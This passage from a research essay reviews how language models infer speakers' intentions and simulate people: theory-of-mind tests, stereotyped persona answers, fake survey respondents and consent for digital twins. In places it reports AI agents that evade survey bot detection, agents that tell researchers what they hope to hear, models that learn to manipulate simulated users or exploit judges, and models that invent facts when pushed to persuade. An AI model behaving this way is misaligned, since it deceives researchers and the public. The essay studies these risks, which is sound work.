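The second premise is close to a mathematical truth if "accurate" means matching the real distribution of replies. Suppose that half of the people invited to a party want to go, and 90% of them accept. Of those who don't want to go, 20% accept out of politeness. If the earlier conversation reveals who wants to go, the lowest possible average loss is 0.413 nats. The best prediction for a model that doesn't use this information is a 55% chance of acceptance for everyone, with a loss of 0.688 nats. A model can only do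 better if its predictions change with the information, so something inside it must change too.

A model doesn't need to represent wanting to go in order to reach the lower loss. If everyone who wants to go happens to write "party" with an exclamation mark, the model can detect the punctuation instead. The premise includes the words "across enough situations" to rule out such shortcuts, since a cue of this kind will fail somewhere. But real models are accurate in some situations and inaccurate in others, and the premise doesn't specify how many situations are enough.

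*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argues that language models sometimes infer partial, approximate versions of an author's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these influence what the model writes next. Andreas first demonstrates this by training a small network on 10,000 articles from an invented encyclopedia, without author labels. A third of the encyclopedia's authors believe one set of statements, a third believe another set, and the rest believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions.

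A simple classifier could identify the type of author 98% of the time from the network's internal state partway through an article. When Andreas set the starting state to the average for the first type, the network wrote as that type 89% of the time. So the network had inferred a hidden fact about the author, and that inference controlled its writing.

He also reviews studies of real text. In one, researchers trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings. The activity of a single unit predicted with 92% accuracy whether a film review was positive, and raising or lowering that activity changed the tone of the reviews the network wrote. In another, researchers edited a model's representation of a beaker from full to empty, and the model stopped writing instructions to pour it out. More recently, *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*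 (2026) investigates how models keep a character's belief separate from the truth.

These results are good evidence that predicting text can produce representations of an author's state. But a reviewer's opinion affects nearly every sentence of a review, whereas a guest's reluctance may show in only one remark. A review also gives one person's point of view, while a conversation has at least two people who know different things. Andreas describes the results as narrow slices of belief and intention that are useful for specific tasks.

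### How strongly likelihood rewards it

The third premise is true, but the gain can be very small. In the party example, using the clue lowers the loss by 0.275 nats. If only one reply in fifty depends on such a clue, the average gain is 0.0055 nats per reply. A small model may lower its loss more by learning how people punctuate.

Hidden reasoning might help a model predict speech, because the model can write down what the speaker seems to want before it predicts the reply. In one example from Gandhi and colleagues, a mother is talking to a sick child. In the real conversation, she notices a rash and decides to take the child to the doctor. In the reply from the model trained with hidden reasoning, she promises to call the doctor and stay at home with the child. The model with plain fine-tuning writes "Maybe you should go to the doctor", as if the child could go alone.

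In the second example, someone's cat has run away, and they still hope it will return. In the real reply, the other person shares that hope and asks whether the owner might get another pet. The reasoning model's reply is that the speaker is sorry and has a very cute cat too. The fine-tuned model's reply is a question about where the cat went, which the owner has just explained.

Unlike the fine-tuned model, the reasoning model keeps track in both cases of who is speaking to whom and what the owner has already said. Losing track of what the owner has said is a failure to use the text rather than a failure to grasp an intention. The reasoning model's reply about the cat isn't clearly a success either, since some owners would find it tactless to mention someone else's cute cat at that moment.

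Two hand-picked examples can show that a model can produce such replies, but not how often it does. Even if the two models were equally good, the reasoning model would have the better reply in both of two random conversations about a quarter of the time. Researchers who can choose from a hundred conversations will almost certainly find two like this. A fairer test would fix the kinds of situation in advance, sample several replies from each model, and have people count the lapses without knowing which model wrote each reply.

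The training data also makes it harder to draw conclusions about real speakers. If one person wrote both sides of a DailyDialog conversation, that writer knew what both characters wanted, and a mother's lines reflect the writer's idea of a mother. A model can learn to predict such dialogues well without training on conversations between people who don't know each other's thoughts.

### The octopus and three meanings of grounding

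The best-known argument against the conclusion is a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English at first, but it is so good at finding patterns that it learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

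The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends plans for a coconut catapult, it can reply acceptably with the kind of praise B usually gives. Then a bear attacks A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to use them as a weapon. The octopus doesn't know what bears or sticks are, so it cannot help.

This challenges the third premise by suggesting that training on text alone can't make a predictor accurate across enough situations. It doesn't refute the second, because the octopus never reached that accuracy. A modern language model has an advantage over the octopus, at least on bears, because its training text contains plenty of advice about them, while the octopus had only two islanders' messages to learn from.

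Bender and Koller's general argument is harder to answer. They define meaning as the relation between words and what the speaker intends to convey, and argue that a system trained only on words cannot learn that relation. Andreas would reply that people wrote the words with intentions, so the words contain evidence about those intentions, just as the Amazon reviews contained evidence about their writers' opinions. This is a good reply for the kinds of intention people commonly have, but such evidence doesn't show what a particular person intends on a particular day.

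Part of the disagreement comes from the word "grounding", which has at least three meanings. A regular customer asking a barista for "the usual" illustrates all three. In the first sense, grounding is the link between words and the world. The barista has to know which drink this is and can see whether the milk has run out. In the second sense, it is the common ground that speakers build, which the philosopher Robert Stalnaker and the psychologist Herbert Clark both studied. Here it includes the customer's earlier orders and the fact that each of them knows the other remembers. In the third sense, it is access to this speaker's actual aims. The customer might prefer tea today but ask for the usual to avoid holding up the queue.

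The octopus argument is mainly about the first sense. A camera in the café would supply some of that link, but it would not show that she wanted tea. UserLM's short statement of intent supplies something like the third sense without the first. A model could predict "the usual" with none of the three, by counting what she said on other mornings.

### A test that fluent imitation cannot pass

A test of the second premise needs cases in which following the speaker's intent and following the usual pattern of words lead to different predictions. One way to construct them is to take two situations, *x*₁ and *x*₂, that differ in a single important fact, and collect a real reply to each, *y*₁ and *y*₂. The score is

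$$\Delta = \log \frac{p(y_1 \mid x_1)}{p(y_1 \mid x_2)} + \log \frac{p(y_2 \mid x_2)}{p(y_2 \mid x_1)}$$

Suppose a colleague invites a woman to dinner. In *x*₁ she has told a friend that she likes him, and she accepts. In *x*₂ she has told the friend that she is trying to avoid him, and she declines. If the model gives each reply a probability of 0.02 in its own situation and 0.01 in the other, Δ is 2 ln 2, or about 1.39. A model that ignores what she told her friend scores zero, even if its replies sound natural and match her spelling and tone, because each reply is scored in both situations.

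Most existing tests of whether a model understands intent and social context ask it questions about a story. They can show whether the model works out what a character believes, but not whether a person it simulates would speak in line with their beliefs.

### Changing one fact

In the standard false-belief test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. A child who can distinguish Sally's belief from the truth will say that Sally is going to look in the basket. Psychologists call the ability to reason about other people's mental states theory of mind. Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 passed such tests about as well as nine-year-olds. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) then changed one or two facts in Kosinski's stories so that the usual answer became wrong.

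In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". In another, John puts a cat in a basket, and Mark moves it to a box while John is out. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested four reasoning models (GPT-5, a Claude model, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini) on new stories with the same kinds of change. The last column shows the average of their scores.

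| Change to the story | GPT-3.5's probability for the wrong answer (%) | Reasoning models' average score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95 | 94 |
| Sam cannot read | 98 | 81 |
| A trusted friend has told Sam what is in the bag | 97 | 94 |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87 | 88 |
| Mark has told John that he will move the cat | 97 | 100 |
| The basket and box are transparent | 94 | 13 |
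| The cat is *on* the basket and then *on* the box | 97 | 0 |

Ullman argued that such failures should outweigh a good average score. If a machine gets a hundred small multiplications right but fails completely on 213 × 261, it has probably memorised answers rather than learned to multiply. Natalie Shapira and colleagues made a similar case in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2024), named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language.

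The newer models have largely overcome the first five changes, and they can't have memorised the answers because the stories were new. Each average comes from only eight answers, so small differences between rows mean little. In the stories for the last two rows, John should see the cat as soon as he comes in, but the models almost always predicted that he would look where he had left it. In its reasoning summary for one such story, about a flower, Claude described the story as a classic false-belief task and then gave the standard answer to that task.

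de Haan and colleagues suspect that these two changes are hard because one has to picture the room. They believe the models mostly have the necessary ability, and that reasoning helps them apply it more reliably. Claude got full marks on the other ten questions with reasoning turned on and 70% with it turned off. Since the researchers did not give the new stories to people, it is unclear how many readers would also overlook the transparent box.

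These models had substantial training besides next-token prediction, so their success is only weak evidence of what that objective alone rewards. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*. They varied whether a character was present when someone moved an object, and measured the probabilities that 41 open models assigned to the two possible locations. Fourteen of the models were reliably sensitive to the change. The best models were right 74.5% of the time and the average model 56.4%, compared with 82.7% for people.

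Larger models did better, by about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size, and further training to follow instructions made no clear difference. Both results fit the third premise, since a larger model has the capacity to learn things that lower its loss only slightly. But no model's probabilities fully accounted for the effect of the character's knowledge on people's answers. All the models were from older families such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, so a current base model might come closer.

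*Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) reports that frontier models still struggle with harder tests, which have more characters and longer chains of events. Scores rose substantially when a separate program parsed the story and kept track of where everything was, so a model that fails such a test may have lost track of the objects rather than misunderstood what the characters believe.

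### Solving the puzzle and predicting people

People scored 82.7%, so they make mistakes too, and a simulator should make them at the same rate. A study in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a story in which Alice puts her violin in a blue container. While she is out, her sister moves it to a red one and rearranges the four containers. Models had to predict the percentage of people who would choose each container as the place where Alice will look.

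GPT-5 predicted 80 to 85% for the blue container, but only 59 to 71% of people chose it. In about half of its reasoning traces, GPT-5 cited research in which 80 to 90% of people chose the original container, but those studies typically used two containers, not four. The older GPT-4o-mini made the opposite mistake and predicted the violin's actual location.

GPT-5 made this error even though it clearly had the right answer to the puzzle. Predicting people's responses also requires estimating how often they get confused, so a good score on theory-of-mind tests is not enough to make a model a good simulator.

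### Hiding a fact from one speaker

Another kind of test changes a fact the speaker can't know and checks that the prediction stays the same. For example, if a buyer's secret limit rises from $80 to $95 and the simulated seller asks for more, even though the buyer has said nothing different, the model is wrongly using the buyer's private information to predict what the seller says.

Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Is this the real life?*, measured how much leaked private information can make a simulation look more successful than it is. They used 90 social situations in which each character has a private goal, such as selling a chair for $100 or buying it for $80. In one version, a single model wrote the whole conversation knowing both goals. In another, two separate agents each saw only their own character's goal and secrets. In a third, the two agents could also see each other's goals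 and secrets. GPT-3.5 and Mixtral generated the conversations, and GPT-4 scored how well the characters achieved their goals.

The single writer scored much higher than the agents with private information, and human raters found its dialogue more natural. In one task, two strangers at a party had to find out whether they shared a friend. The single writer typically brought up the friend's name 13% of the way through the conversation, compared with 39% for the separate agents. Its characters seemed to guess correctly at once because the writer could see both lists of friends. When the agents could see each other's information, they did about as well as the single writer.

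In bargaining, the single writer's characters agreed on a sale 94% of the time and the separate agents only 30%. Here, however, letting the agents see each other's goals was not enough to match the single writer's scores, so the single writer evidently also made its characters too agreeable. The 30% rate may well be closer to that of real buyers and sellers, but nobody made the comparison.

Zhou and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 on 1,252 of the single writer's conversations. As a separate agent, it became as natural as the single writer and closed 93% of sales, but it hardly improved at finding the mutual friend. It had learned to guess names early, as the scripted characters did, but it lacked the information that made their guesses right. The model had clearly learned to imitate successful conversations, but not how people cope with what they don't know.

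It doesn't show that every model trained on dialogue will do this. GPT-3.5 and Mixtral are old, and the training conversations were scripts, in which no speaker had to find anything out. Training on recorded talk between people with different information would reward a model for representing who knows what, as the third premise requires.

Later models also do better on tasks involving hidden information, though not uniformly. FANToM consists of questions about conversations that some characters partly missed, and a model gets credit only if it answers every question of a given type correctly. In results reprinted by de Haan and colleagues, GPT-4o got full credit on 11% of conversations, DeepSeek R1 on 38% and OpenAI's o1-preview on 44%. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), the task was to plan and act so as to give someone a false belief. GPT-5 succeeded 25 percentage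 points more often than people did, while Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded 18 points less often than people.

Results are similar in games against an adaptive opponent. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), models and people played an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk while a computerised employer tries to anticipate the choice. GPT-5 earned about as much as people did. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.0 Flash earned less, but all three improved when told to predict the employer's move first.

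Gemini's earnings rose from 14.2 to 22.4 points per round, although its predictions were right less often than a coin toss. Better play therefore doesn't prove that a model has correctly predicted what its opponent will do. The employer was an algorithm, and skill at predicting an algorithm may not carry over to people.

### Sarcasm and polite refusals

Sarcasm and white lies test whether a model can infer a speaker's intent beyond the literal words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4 already did better than people on tests of irony and other non-literal speech, but adds that the model's training data probably included those tests. The reasoning models that de Haan and colleagues tested got full marks for explaining white lies and between 83% and 100% for sarcasm.

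Claude and Grok-3-mini made one sarcasm error, on a story about a boy who is cleaning the kitchen. He opens a cabinet, and a bag of flour bursts all over the room. His father walks in and remarks on how clean everything is. Both models considered sarcasm but decided that the father had not yet seen the flour. The wording allows that reading, but most people would reject it because they can imagine the room.

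A polite refusal would be harder, and none of these test batteries includes one. Suppose two people answer an invitation with "I'd love to, but I can't this week." One means it and the other never wants to go. Their words are identical, so the model can only distinguish them using the rest of its input. The one who means it is more likely to suggest another day, so a model that follows intent should predict that suggestion next with higher probability for that person than for the other.

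The same example shows why an LLM judge cannot supply the missing intent. In HumanLM's training, a judge checks the simulator's guesses about stance and emotion against the real reply. Wu and colleagues define these states as a function of the reply, so two people who send the same reply to the same message are assigned the same states. A judge that reads "I'd love to" will probably record warmth towards the invitation in both cases. If the simulator also guesses warmth, it gets a full score for both speakers, and the training cannot detect that one of them felt none.

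Such labels may still improve the simulated replies, as they seem to have done for HumanLM. But they describe how a text comes across, and a high score means that the simulator's text comes across the same way. Evidence of the speaker's intent has to come from somewhere other than the reply. Researchers could ask people privately what they meant just after they wrote the reply, although people may not answer honestly. Or they could assign the aims, telling half of the participants to get out of an invitation without giving offence and the other half to accept if they possibly can. They would then know every speaker's intent when they ran the test above.

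## Harms from simulated people

A simulator can misjudge a speaker's intent and still sound right. This misleads a researcher who wants to know what people think, but it doesn't hinder someone who wants to pass machine-written text off as human. More accurate simulators would help both, so better training prevents only the harms caused by inaccuracy.

### Groups as outsiders see them

Few people mention in their writing that they are blind, and much of the text that does mention blindness is by sighted people. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, argue that a model told to answer as a member of a group will therefore often answer as outsiders imagine that group. For example, when they asked GPT-4 for a visually impaired person's view of immigration, its answer mentioned being unable to see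 images of crowds at the border.

They tested the idea with 3,200 participants in the United States and 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. For each identity, they compared the models' answers with those of people who have it and with outsiders' imitations of those people. The open-ended questions covered what it is like to be such a person in America, what they think about political topics, and how they would judge or reword a message. In 2023 they collected 100 answers per identity from each of four chat models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored).

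Six measures of similarity, based on wording, meaning and ratings on a five-point scale, gave 24 comparisons for the question about life in America and 48 for the two political questions. The table shows how often the models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations:

| Identity in the prompt | Life in America (of 24) | Political opinions (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 | 15 |
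| Person with impaired vision | 18 | 27 |
| Non-binary person | 16 | 32 |
| Generation Z | no majority | 27 |
| Woman | no majority | 26 |

The problem affects some identities much more than others, and it did not appear when the task was to judge or reword a message. White people are at the top of the first column, perhaps because they seldom mention their own race and leave others to write about it. Wang and colleagues consider the error more harmful for groups that others have long spoken for. For instance, caretakers of autistic people have pressed for medical treatment when autistic people wanted accommodations and less stigma.

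The models' answers also varied less than people's for nearly every identity and measure. In 100 answers, the GPT models typically used only three of the five points on the scale. When simulating non-binary people, the models often complained that others ignored their pronouns, while real participants described more complicated situations, such as using both "he" and "they". *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) also reports less varied self-descriptions for non-binary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas than for other groups.

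Wang and colleagues blame this flattening on likelihood training, which they say rewards the most likely answer. But likelihood is highest when a model gives each answer a probability equal to its true share, as in the town that votes 60/40. Post-training is a more probable cause, and Wang and colleagues also suspect it in the GPT models. They tested no base models, so their experiment can't separate the two explanations. If post-training is the cause, newer models need not have the problem, although Wang and colleagues expect it to persist. They make no claim about models trained on text linked to its author's identity, such as Kolluri and colleagues' Socrates.

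They also tried three remedies:

- Replacing "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre usually brought the answers closer to those of Black participants. Names did less for White personas.
- Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, did not produce human variety. At 1.4, GPT-4 wrote nonsense, and its answers were still less varied than people's on three of the four measures.
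- If the aim is only to collect many different ideas, demographic labels are unnecessary. Random personal details, such as having a cat named George, produced the widest range of answers in three of the four models.

Newer models still exaggerate how much demographics explain people's answers. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models demographic profiles from an American survey and a 63-country survey, then calculated how much of the variation in answers each demographic attribute explained. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% in the simulated answers. That is an extreme case, and the median exaggeration on the American questions was 3 to 10 percentage points. The smallest model exaggerated least.

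A loss of variety within groups produces the effect that Chen and colleagues measured. They call this effect the opposite of flattening because they use "flattening" to mean the loss of differences between groups. Suppose differences between groups contribute 1 unit of variance and differences within them contribute 9, so group membership explains 10% of the total. If a model reduces the 9 to 1, membership explains 50%, even though the group averages haven't changed.

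Such errors can lead to bad decisions. When Chen and colleagues asked the models for percentages, the totals for the whole American sample were close to the real ones, but a team that used the simulated answers to find the group most strongly in favour of something would have picked the wrong group in 50 to 72% of cases.

Stereotypes can also appear when a model invents the people. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) had five models create personas to fit answers to personality questionnaires. When the answers indicated maximum psychoticism, a trait associated with coldness and aggression, several models overrepresented non-binary and LGBTQ+ people among the personas.

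Anthis and colleagues expect richer information about each person to reduce these errors, as interviews did in Park and colleagues' study. Most of the harm described here therefore comes from poor simulation. Leaving people out is the exception, because a researcher with a perfect simulator would still be deciding which people to replace.

### Fake respondents in real surveys

Online survey companies pay participants for each completed questionnaire, which gives dishonest participants a reason to let software fill it in. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an AI agent that answered surveys while keeping up a consistent persona. It evaded detection in 99.8% of 6,000 attempts, according to 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*. Westwood concluded in *PNAS* in 2025 that researchers can no longer assume "that a coherent response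 is a human response" (abstract reprinted in DC Sociological Society, *An AI threat to online survey research?*, 2025).

Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026) reports that 10 to 52 fake answers, at five cents each, would have reversed the predicted winner in seven national polls before the 2024 presidential election. These small numbers reflect the closeness of the race as much as the capability of the agent. If a poll of 1,500 people puts one candidate ahead by 735 to 720, 16 fake answers reverse the lead, but a one-point lead with a margin of error of about five points is not a firm prediction. Larger distortions are also cheap, though, since 78 fake answers, costing $3.90, would put the other candidate ahead by four points.

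An agent simulating participants could also bias an experiment by inferring what the researcher hopes to find and giving answers that confirm it, even if nobody told it to.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reply to Westwood* that passing a survey's checks is easier than staying in a panel undetected. Companies such as Prolific track each account's identity, devices and behaviour across many surveys, and Westwood did not test his agent against this tracking. They also object that he withheld his code, which makes misuse harder but prevents others from checking his results. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, and *PNAS* rejected the reply. Still, their distinction is sound, though it does not settle how many respondents are fake.

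Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried to measure this. They gave 12 detection tests to 211 people in person and to several AI agents, and kept the five tests that almost everyone passed and many agents failed. Every commercial agent with simple instructions failed at least one of the five. The researchers then ran the survey on seven platforms:

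| Source of respondents | Failed at least one test (%) |
|---|---|
| People tested in person | 2.4 |
| Prolific | 6.0 |
| Verasight | 8.6 |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8 |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8 |
| Clickworker | 14.3 |
| Qualtrics panel | 19.6 |
| CloudResearch Standard/MTurk | 41.0 |

These rates are not exact measures of the share of respondents who are AI agents. A person who looks up an answer and pastes it in might also fail the tests, and each platform's sample had only 76 to 205 respondents. Prolific's rate was not significantly higher than that of the people tested in person. The tests can also miss agents that have human help, and one combination of agent and human went undetected in a third of its runs.

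An agent whose designer knew all the tests in advance was never caught, though the designer did not attempt one of the five tests. The agent cost $6.23 per survey and participants earned $1, so nobody would use it to make money. But someone who wanted to change a poll might accept the price, because the 16 fake answers in the example would cost about $100, plus the cost of the accounts.

Fake answers also changed a result in Zhang and colleagues' own survey. MTurk respondents rated using AI to complete surveys as far more ethical than in-person participants did (2.33 against 0.86 on average). After the researchers removed everyone who had failed a test, the difference was no longer significant.

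A study funded by Prolific also found that platforms differ greatly. Its detector flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but around 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* Neither study shows how often real participants get help from a chatbot. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports that 45% of participants in a pilot on Prolific copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question, although this doesn't prove that they used a chatbot.

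Zhang and colleagues recommend that researchers protect their work by varying their tests, continually checking them against people they have met in person, and monitoring the platforms independently. Westwood wants survey companies to have to prove that their participants are real.

Contamination also undermines the main safeguard for honest simulations, correcting them with a small human sample. If 41% of the 200 "voters" in the earlier tax example were agents that answered as the simulator did, the measured error would fall from 6 points to 3.5, and the corrected estimate would be 58.5% instead of 56%.

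Better simulators would make all this harder to detect. A more faithful simulator might distort averages less when participants use it only to save time, but someone who wants to manipulate a poll can tell it what to answer.

### Messages that pass for a person's

A user model realistic enough to be useful for testing could also help someone fake complaints, reviews or public comments. Naous and colleagues warn that current detectors do not easily recognise UserLM's text, which one detector rated nearly as natural as real users' messages. UserLM probably also lacks the usual safety training, because they built it from a base model. They released it publicly for research and hope that others will build better detectors. Gul and colleagues' results suggest that this is possible when a detector's developer has samples of the simulator's output, but a website's operators won't know which simulator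 produced a fake complaint.

A simulated audience can also help someone choose what to say. The town's tax campaign could write 100 flyers, test them all on simulated voters and print the one with the largest predicted effect. Suppose the flyers' real effects average 2 points with a standard deviation of 1, and the simulator's predictions correlate at 0.5 with the real effects but are twice as large.

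| Flyer | Average effect on real voters (points) |
|---|---|
| One chosen at random | 2.0 |
| The simulator's favourite | 3.3 |
| The best of the 100 | 4.5 |

If the effects are normally distributed, the simulator predicts about 9 points for the flyer it ranks highest, so the flyer will do less well than the campaign expects. But it is still better than one chosen at random, and the search cost almost nothing. A campaign can therefore use even a mediocre simulator to make its messages more persuasive. Ashokkumar and colleagues' results for studies that compare many interventions suggest that GPT-4 can help with such choices about as well as a pool of experts.

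The calculation assumes that the campaign only selects from flyers it has already written. If the campaign instead trains a model to write whatever the simulated voters like best, the model will also learn to exploit the simulator's errors, as happened with the LLM judges, and less of the gain will carry over to real voters. The model may also learn to manipulate people, as models did when Williams, Carroll and colleagues rewarded them for the approval of simulated users.

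Pressure to persuade can make a model less accurate, even without any intent to deceive. David Rand, who studies persuasion by AI, told 404 Media that misleading claims are not in themselves more persuasive. He thinks a model pushed to give more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones and makes some up.

In *The benefits and dangers of anthropomorphic conversational agents*, Peter, Riemer and West (2025) discuss chatbots that talk like people. They review research suggesting that recent models match or surpass many people at writing persuasively and empathetically and at inferring a user's traits from text, without any real empathy or social understanding. A chatbot with these skills can adapt its appeal to each person during the conversation. Peter and colleagues call the pull of such systems "anthropomorphic seduction" (quoted in Bownds, 2025, *Benefits and dangers of anthropomorphic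 conversational agents*) and ask whether developers should make chatbots less human.

In an article published by the University of Sydney, they also acknowledge benefits, such as persuading people to donate or to give up conspiracy theories. They don't expect companies to stop humanising their products voluntarily, and they call for regulation. Better simulation would not reduce this danger, because the danger depends on the skills that developers are trying to improve.

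### Consent to being simulated

The remedy for misrepresentation is to collect more information about each person. Anthis and colleagues suggest adding participants' emails, messages and social media posts to their interviews, and even text written by their friends, family or coworkers. A participant can agree to share her inbox, but it also contains messages from people who have not agreed to share them.

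Whether it is legal to build a model of a person depends on the country and on who is building it. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation covers any information about an identifiable person, including public posts and guesses about their opinions. A company or university needs a legal basis to use this information, which can be consent but doesn't have to be. The rules are stricter for sensitive subjects such as health, religion and politics.

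The United States has no general federal privacy law, although several states have their own. Federal rules for research on human subjects apply to studies that the government funds or conducts, and many universities apply them to their other studies too. Researchers who interview people or use identifiable private information generally need informed consent, unless the study is exempt or the requirement is waived, and an ethics board often reviews the study. The rules usually don't cover public posts because they aren't private. A start-up that uses its own money to build twins from public posts doesn't normally need an ethics board's approval.

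Even clear consent may not cover everything a digital twin can do. A survey participant sees each question and can skip any she dislikes. Her twin will answer questions that nobody thought of when she signed the form, including ones she would have refused. A consent form for a twin should therefore specify who may question it, about what and for how long.

One defence of simulating people without their consent is that pollsters and advertisers have long predicted opinions from statistics without asking permission. This is a good defence of research that reports only averages, which reveal little about any one person, but a weaker one for a digital twin of a named individual. If the twin is inaccurate, it attributes opinions to her that she doesn't hold. Better training makes that less likely, but increases the risk that the twin will reveal opinions she has chosen to keep private.

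Accurate prediction could also replace asking people at all. Wang and colleagues quote Geddes's warning about predicting how individuals will vote: "When prediction is cheap, allowing individuals to retain decisional autonomy will feel increasingly costly."

Participants can also withdraw their consent, and European law requires that this be as easy as giving it. Researchers who relied on consent must then normally delete the data, unless another legal basis applies or deletion would seriously impair the research. In the United States, participants may leave a study at any time, but federal guidance generally allows researchers to keep data they have already collected.

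If a digital twin consists of an interview transcript in a prompt, deleting the transcript removes the twin. If the developer trained a model's weights on many people's records, no single part of the model contains one person's answers, so the only sure way to remove that person's influence is to retrain the model without their records. The European Data Protection Board said in 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that regulators can in some cases order its deletion.

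Even then, a developer can simulate her from a few demographic facts and what the model has learned about other people, though less accurately than from her own record.
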